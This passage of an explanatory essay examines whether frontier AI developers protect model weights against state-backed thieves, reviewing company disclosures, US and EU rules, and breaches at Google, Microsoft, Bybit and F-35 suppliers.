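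OpenAI has the most conventional set of outside checks. It holds ISO 27001 certification, an international standard for managing information security, and auditors examine its controls for a SOC 2 Type II report. Customers often ask suppliers for both. These checks help show that a company has reasonable controls and follows them, but a company can pass without facing an attack by a hundred professionals over a year. OpenAI also uses outside penetration testers, who try to break in, but it does not publish their findings.

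In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman says he would like transparent external audits, or at least shared test results and statements, for example that competent testers tried a particular attack and failed. He also wants a record of past incidents, which he says OpenAI has declined to share, and a list of the attackers OpenAI does and doesn't plan to withstand, an idea he credits to Anthropic.

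Anthropic publishes more about its limits but also withholds a good deal. Its August report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but removed the caveats from the public version without indicating which six had them. A reader of that version therefore knows that most of the controls have some weakness, but can't tell whether the weaknesses are trivial. At least 200 employees can read the full report.

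Anthropic's policy requires an outside expert to review the report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic must also arrange a review, which may be private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. The reviewer must know how to test models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from breaking into a data centre. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked. Neither review independently tests how well Anthropic protects its weights from a state. Anthropic has also said that it will embed independent evaluators in the company with deeper access to models and internal information, and it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this. These evaluators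 could report on security if they had the right expertise and permission.

Congress can ask for information the public can't see, as Khanna did in his letters of 30 September 2026. The number of known theft attempts would be hard to interpret alone, because a company that reported fifty might be under heavier attack than one that reported two, or might just be better at noticing attacks. It would be more useful to know which attackers each company assumes it faces, who last tested its defences against them, and how far the testers got. A company could give the committee those details in private, which would inform legislators without helping thieves, but investors and competitors would learn nothing new.

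### Which attackers the rules name

Existing rules mostly let developers decide which attackers they should be able to stop. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to set a security goal specifying the attackers their measures are intended to stop. The goal has to include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, so it has to include states only if the developer expects attacks from them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

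OpenAI says its governance framework is the public summary of the document it keeps under the Code. It may therefore have told European officials, and no one else, which attackers its security is meant to stop. That would satisfy the regulator but leave customers and legislators elsewhere without a commitment they could hold the company to.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". An amateur hacker and a foreign intelligence service are both external parties, so a developer can comply without working out which of them it could stop. The requirement also excludes the weights of models that customers are already using, which for a closed developer are just as secret and almost as valuable.

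New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 called for reasonable protection against misuse and unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", which at least suggested nation-states. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary promise by six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The audit could improve security if the auditor had to test each company against a named class of attacker. If a company may choose the class itself, the auditor could truthfully report that the company meets its own standard while a foreign intelligence service is copying its model weights.

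California might not hear about such a theft either. Under SB 53, a developer must report stolen weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. The law therefore doesn't require a report when a spy copies a model and uses it quietly, or when victims can't trace their injuries back to the model.

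## Companies in other industries that faced state attackers

Few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known, so the best evidence of how companies respond to a state attacker comes from other industries. American Superconductor's case provides a dollar figure for a stolen secret. The cases of Google, Microsoft, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and the F-35 fighter are more useful for understanding how hard companies try to keep a state out, and why.

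### Google after Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that hackers in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. It announced this a month later, in *A new approach to China* (2010), and said that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted. Google thought a main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The hackers seem to have got into only two accounts, where they could see subject lines but not the emails themselves.

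Later reports made the theft look more serious. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*, citing the New York Times, reports that the hackers of Operation Aurora, as the campaign became known, took the source code of the system that checked passwords for almost all of Google's online services. TechCentral.ie's *Aurora hackers may have accessed law enforcement targets*, citing the Washington Post, reports that they also reached a database of American surveillance orders, from which China could have learned which of its spies the FBI was watching. Google still had its code and its customers, and if the second report is right, some of the worst harm fell on the American government.

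Google rebuilt its internal security anyway. Before the attack, its network had strong outer defenses, but anyone who got past them had wide access inside, according to a speech for Google published by the Aspen Security Forum. Under the replacement, called BeyondCorp, being on the office network no longer determines what someone can open. Google (2019) explains that the system checks every request, not just the first login, and grants access based on information about the user and the device. An intruder who takes over one employee's laptop can therefore reach much less.

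Google also began recording the login credentials it issued, where possible, to detect forgeries (Cyber Safety Review Board, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, 2024). Google hired experts from the NSA and set up Project Zero, a team that hunts for serious software flaws (Low, 2019). The Aspen speaker called the rebuilding expensive, time-consuming and necessary.

Google is the strongest case for the profit argument because its security work after the Aurora attack went beyond what a company is likely to need to stop ordinary criminals. Its business depends on people trusting it with their emails and files, and hackers who understand its password system threaten all of those people at once. Google later used the work as a selling point too. Writing on Google's behalf, Manfra and Snyder (2024) retold the story of Aurora in *CSRB report highlights the need for new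 approaches to securing the public* while offering American public agencies favourable prices for its office software.

But profit may not explain everything Google did. Its co-founder Sergey Brin made it a personal mission to prevent another Aurora, and the company adopted the motto "Never again", according to Low. Google also announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China, even if that meant closing its Chinese search engine and its offices there. Giving up such a large market was unlikely to maximise profit, and Brin's anger may also have led Google to spend more on security than profit alone would justify.

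Other cloud companies' reaction is better evidence for the profit argument, because seeing hackers steal from another company was apparently enough to make them act. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that they too redesigned their login systems because of Aurora. Amazon's cloud business, for example, made each digital signature valid for only one action, and Oracle required every customer to have its own pair of keys.

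Google's new system, BeyondCorp, did not stop Linwei Ding's thefts. It limits what an outsider can do with a stolen laptop, but Ding was a Google engineer with a valid login.

### Microsoft after Storm-0558

Microsoft had learned less from Aurora. In May 2023, the Chinese hacking group Storm-0558, which Google has linked to the group behind Aurora, began reading customers' email on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The hackers had a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for signing in consumers, which let them forge the tokens that show a user has already logged in.

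A flaw in Microsoft's checks made the key work for business accounts too, so the hackers could open almost any mailbox on the service. They chose to open the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft's customers bore most of this loss, and one of them, the State Department, discovered the intrusion through an alarm it had built on a detailed access log. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department didn't have the licence, so it couldn't look back at what the hackers had done before Microsoft warned it. SecurityWeek criticised Microsoft for using its own security problems to sell customers more expensive products. The profit motive worked against security here, because Microsoft charged extra for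 a log that customers could use to detect its failures.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised Microsoft's decision to stop replacing its consumer signing keys. Microsoft used to replace them by hand, but stopped after a major outage linked to that process in 2021. It had not yet finished an automatic system or set up an alarm for old keys.

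That decision was commercially appealing because an outage annoys customers the same day, while an old key does no harm until someone steals it.

A defender of the profit argument could blame this on bad management. The board found that each protection it recommended was already in use at one or more large cloud companies, so the protections were evidently affordable. Microsoft may have bought less security than even its own interests required. But if so, the profit motive had not corrected the mistake in the fourteen years since Aurora, even though Microsoft was one of the world's richest companies and its customers included much of the American government.

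### Whose pressure moved Microsoft

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to improve security, in November 2023, four months before the board finished its report, so the report didn't cause the programme. Microsoft had also given customers more security logs free of charge soon after the intrusion became public, according to Axios' *Government board pins China hack on Microsoft’s 'inadequate' cybersecurity strategies* (2024).

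These early steps could be a response to unhappy customers, political pressure, or both. The government had announced the board's investigation in August, three months before the programme began. Some of the unhappiest customers were government departments, so the commercial and political pressure came partly from the same source.

Some later changes are easier to attribute to the investigation. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had got the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for part of the explanation, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board also recommended holding senior executives accountable, and in May Microsoft announced that part of their pay would depend on meeting security goals (Smith 2024, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). Smith, the company's president,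 told Congress that he accepted responsibility for every failing in the report and that Microsoft was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it.

Competitors applied pressure too. Google's offer to government agencies was obviously meant to take customers from Microsoft. But Manfra and Snyder also complained about restrictive licences and called for open standards that would make insecure products easier to replace. Customers who can't easily leave are a complementary asset in Teece's sense, and they protect a company from punishment for poor security as well as from imitators.

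Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to work full-time on the programme for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, or roughly $6 billion if an engineer costs $200,000 a year. The headcount is Microsoft's own figure, and some of the work was maintenance the company had put off.

In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of that board, credited Microsoft with significant effort. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* is more sceptical of Microsoft's claim that its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) was the largest security project in history, because Microsoft kept developing its main products throughout, whereas it had halted that development for a security campaign in 2002.

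In that earlier campaign, Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features. Satya Nadella, the current chief executive, gave almost the same instruction in 2024, after the board found that the company had drifted away from Gates's. A company can evidently take security very seriously after a scare and then slowly go back to putting features first.

Microsoft's attackers have since become more persistent. In January 2024 the company disclosed a separate breach by Russia's foreign intelligence service, and it later said the intruders had also reached some of its source code. Smith said the Russians used to withdraw once discovered, but had begun to commit more resources and fight for control of the machines.

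### Bybit had every reason to defend itself

Google and Microsoft lost copies of data and exposed other people's secrets, whereas the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost money. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from it in February 2025. Because the theft removed the coins from Bybit's account, the company immediately suffered a loss as large as the thieves' gain. According to Smith, North Korean ministries have long funded part of their budgets through such thefts, so Bybit faced a state that wanted money, as criminals do.

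Bybit kept the coins in a "cold wallet", which is normally offline, and several people had to approve any transfer. The hackers got around this through Safe, which supplied Bybit's approval software. They altered the approval page to show a routine transfer while the signers were handing over control of the wallet. More signers would not have helped if they had all trusted the same page.

The FBI attributed the theft from Bybit to North Korea within a week. Bybit offered a reward for help recovering the coins, and borrowed and bought enough cryptocurrency to cover its customers' balances. Its owners therefore bore the loss, which gave them a reason to care about security even without regulation.

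This counts against the idea that a company will be safe from states once enough of its own money is at stake. It doesn't prove that Bybit had spent too little, because even a company that spends the most profitable amount on security accepts some risk. Bybit also used two protections that RAND recommends for model weights, isolation from the internet and approval by several people, and the attackers defeated both by going through a supplier.

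### The F-35 and its suppliers

The United States had even more reason to protect the F-35 fighter, and far more power to do so. It spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, according to Jeffrey Ladish, and China still stole many of the plans and built a similar aircraft. It is hard to tell how much the theft helped, because engineers designing a stealthy fighter will arrive at some of the same shapes independently.

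The attackers targeted some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used them to reach others. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, wanted to keep the designs secret, but a supplier could have much less reason to. Suppose a parts maker earns $5 million a year and holds drawings that would save a foreign air force $500 million. Losing the whole business would cost the supplier far less than the theft costs the country, so the supplier has no commercial reason to buy enough protection to match the country's loss.

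Lockheed's loss was limited too, because the American government and its allies kept buying the aircraft. The American military lost part of an advantage it had paid for, and its pilots may someday have to fight aircraft built with the stolen data. The Defense Department has since written security requirements into its contracts, and in November 2025 it began to phase in a certification scheme that also covers subcontractors. The government forced this change as the customer, and authorisation for federal use would give it the same kind of leverage over AI developers.

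Frontier developers have similar supply chains. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that Ladish describes as not far from a bunch of teenagers, stole source code and information about graphics cards from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. It also took the login details of 71,000 employees. The hackers got in by deceiving people, without needing secret software flaws.

### What made companies go further

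Companies most often went beyond ordinary commercial security because of a breach. Google and Microsoft both began their largest security programmes within months of being breached. Another company's breach can also prompt this, as it did at Amazon and Oracle, but Microsoft did much less in response to the same warning.

Cloud companies also have a stronger motive to protect what belongs to their customers, because customers who stop trusting them with their secrets have a reason to leave. That motive was weaker when Microsoft could earn more by charging for premium logs than by giving them away, or when customers found it difficult to leave.

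A large government customer can help with security in ways ordinary customers can't. State Department analysts built their own alarm for suspicious access to mailboxes, and the Defense Department can refuse to sign a contract. The Defense Department was a customer for the F-35 from the start, yet attackers stole the plane's designs.

Outside scrutiny had its own effect on Microsoft, although the Cyber Safety Review Board could only make recommendations. Microsoft and the intelligence agencies cooperated with the board, which published a comparison with competitors that made it hard to blame the breach entirely on an unstoppable attacker.

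These conclusions rest on a few famous cases, and failed defences become public more often than successful ones. A company that repels an intelligence service has little reason to say so, and may not know who the attacker was. Dozens of firms could have made themselves secure against states for profit alone.

Companies also leave some failures undisclosed. Ladish notes that most of the names on the NSA's leaked target lists don't appear among publicly disclosed attacks. Google was the only victim of Aurora that both confirmed the attack and publicly blamed China. It may also have been an exception in how much it changed afterward, but too little is known about the other victims to tell. Google and Microsoft also sell security, so their reports about their own improvements may be biased.

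### Where frontier developers stand in late 2026

At least one frontier developer, Google, has already been breached by a state and rebuilt its security afterward. The others meet this condition only in part. OpenAI's scare came from a suspected copier and xAI's from one of its own engineers, not from a foreign intelligence service.

Businesses give developers' models confidential documents and access to their software, and a developer that leaked those could lose customers quickly. But a thief can copy the weights without touching any customer's files, which would give customers less reason to leave than the State Department had after intruders read its email. Security meant to keep customers' trust will therefore protect the weights mainly where the same login systems and networks guard both the weights and customers' files.

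Government business still looks small compared with the leading developers' private sales. A government that depended on one developer's models could demand a lot, including protection for the model weights, but it would first have to decide that it cared about protecting more than its own data.

Scrutiny is increasing, with questions from Congress and promises of outside auditors and evaluators. A body like the Cyber Safety Review Board could learn more than most of these overseers, because it could compare several companies' defences after a real attack. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

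Even where all four conditions hold, they usually lead a company to improve its security only after the first serious theft. Microsoft could cancel the stolen key within two weeks of the State Department's warning, and Bybit could buy coins to replace the stolen ones, but an AI developer can't cancel a stolen copy of its weights.

Rebuilding is also slow compared with progress in AI. Dark Reading's *9 Years After* describes another company that began changing its network after Aurora and still hadn't finished nine years later. More than two and a half years into its security programme, Microsoft reported in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. A frontier developer that began such a programme after losing a model would be protecting models several generations newer by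 the time it finished.
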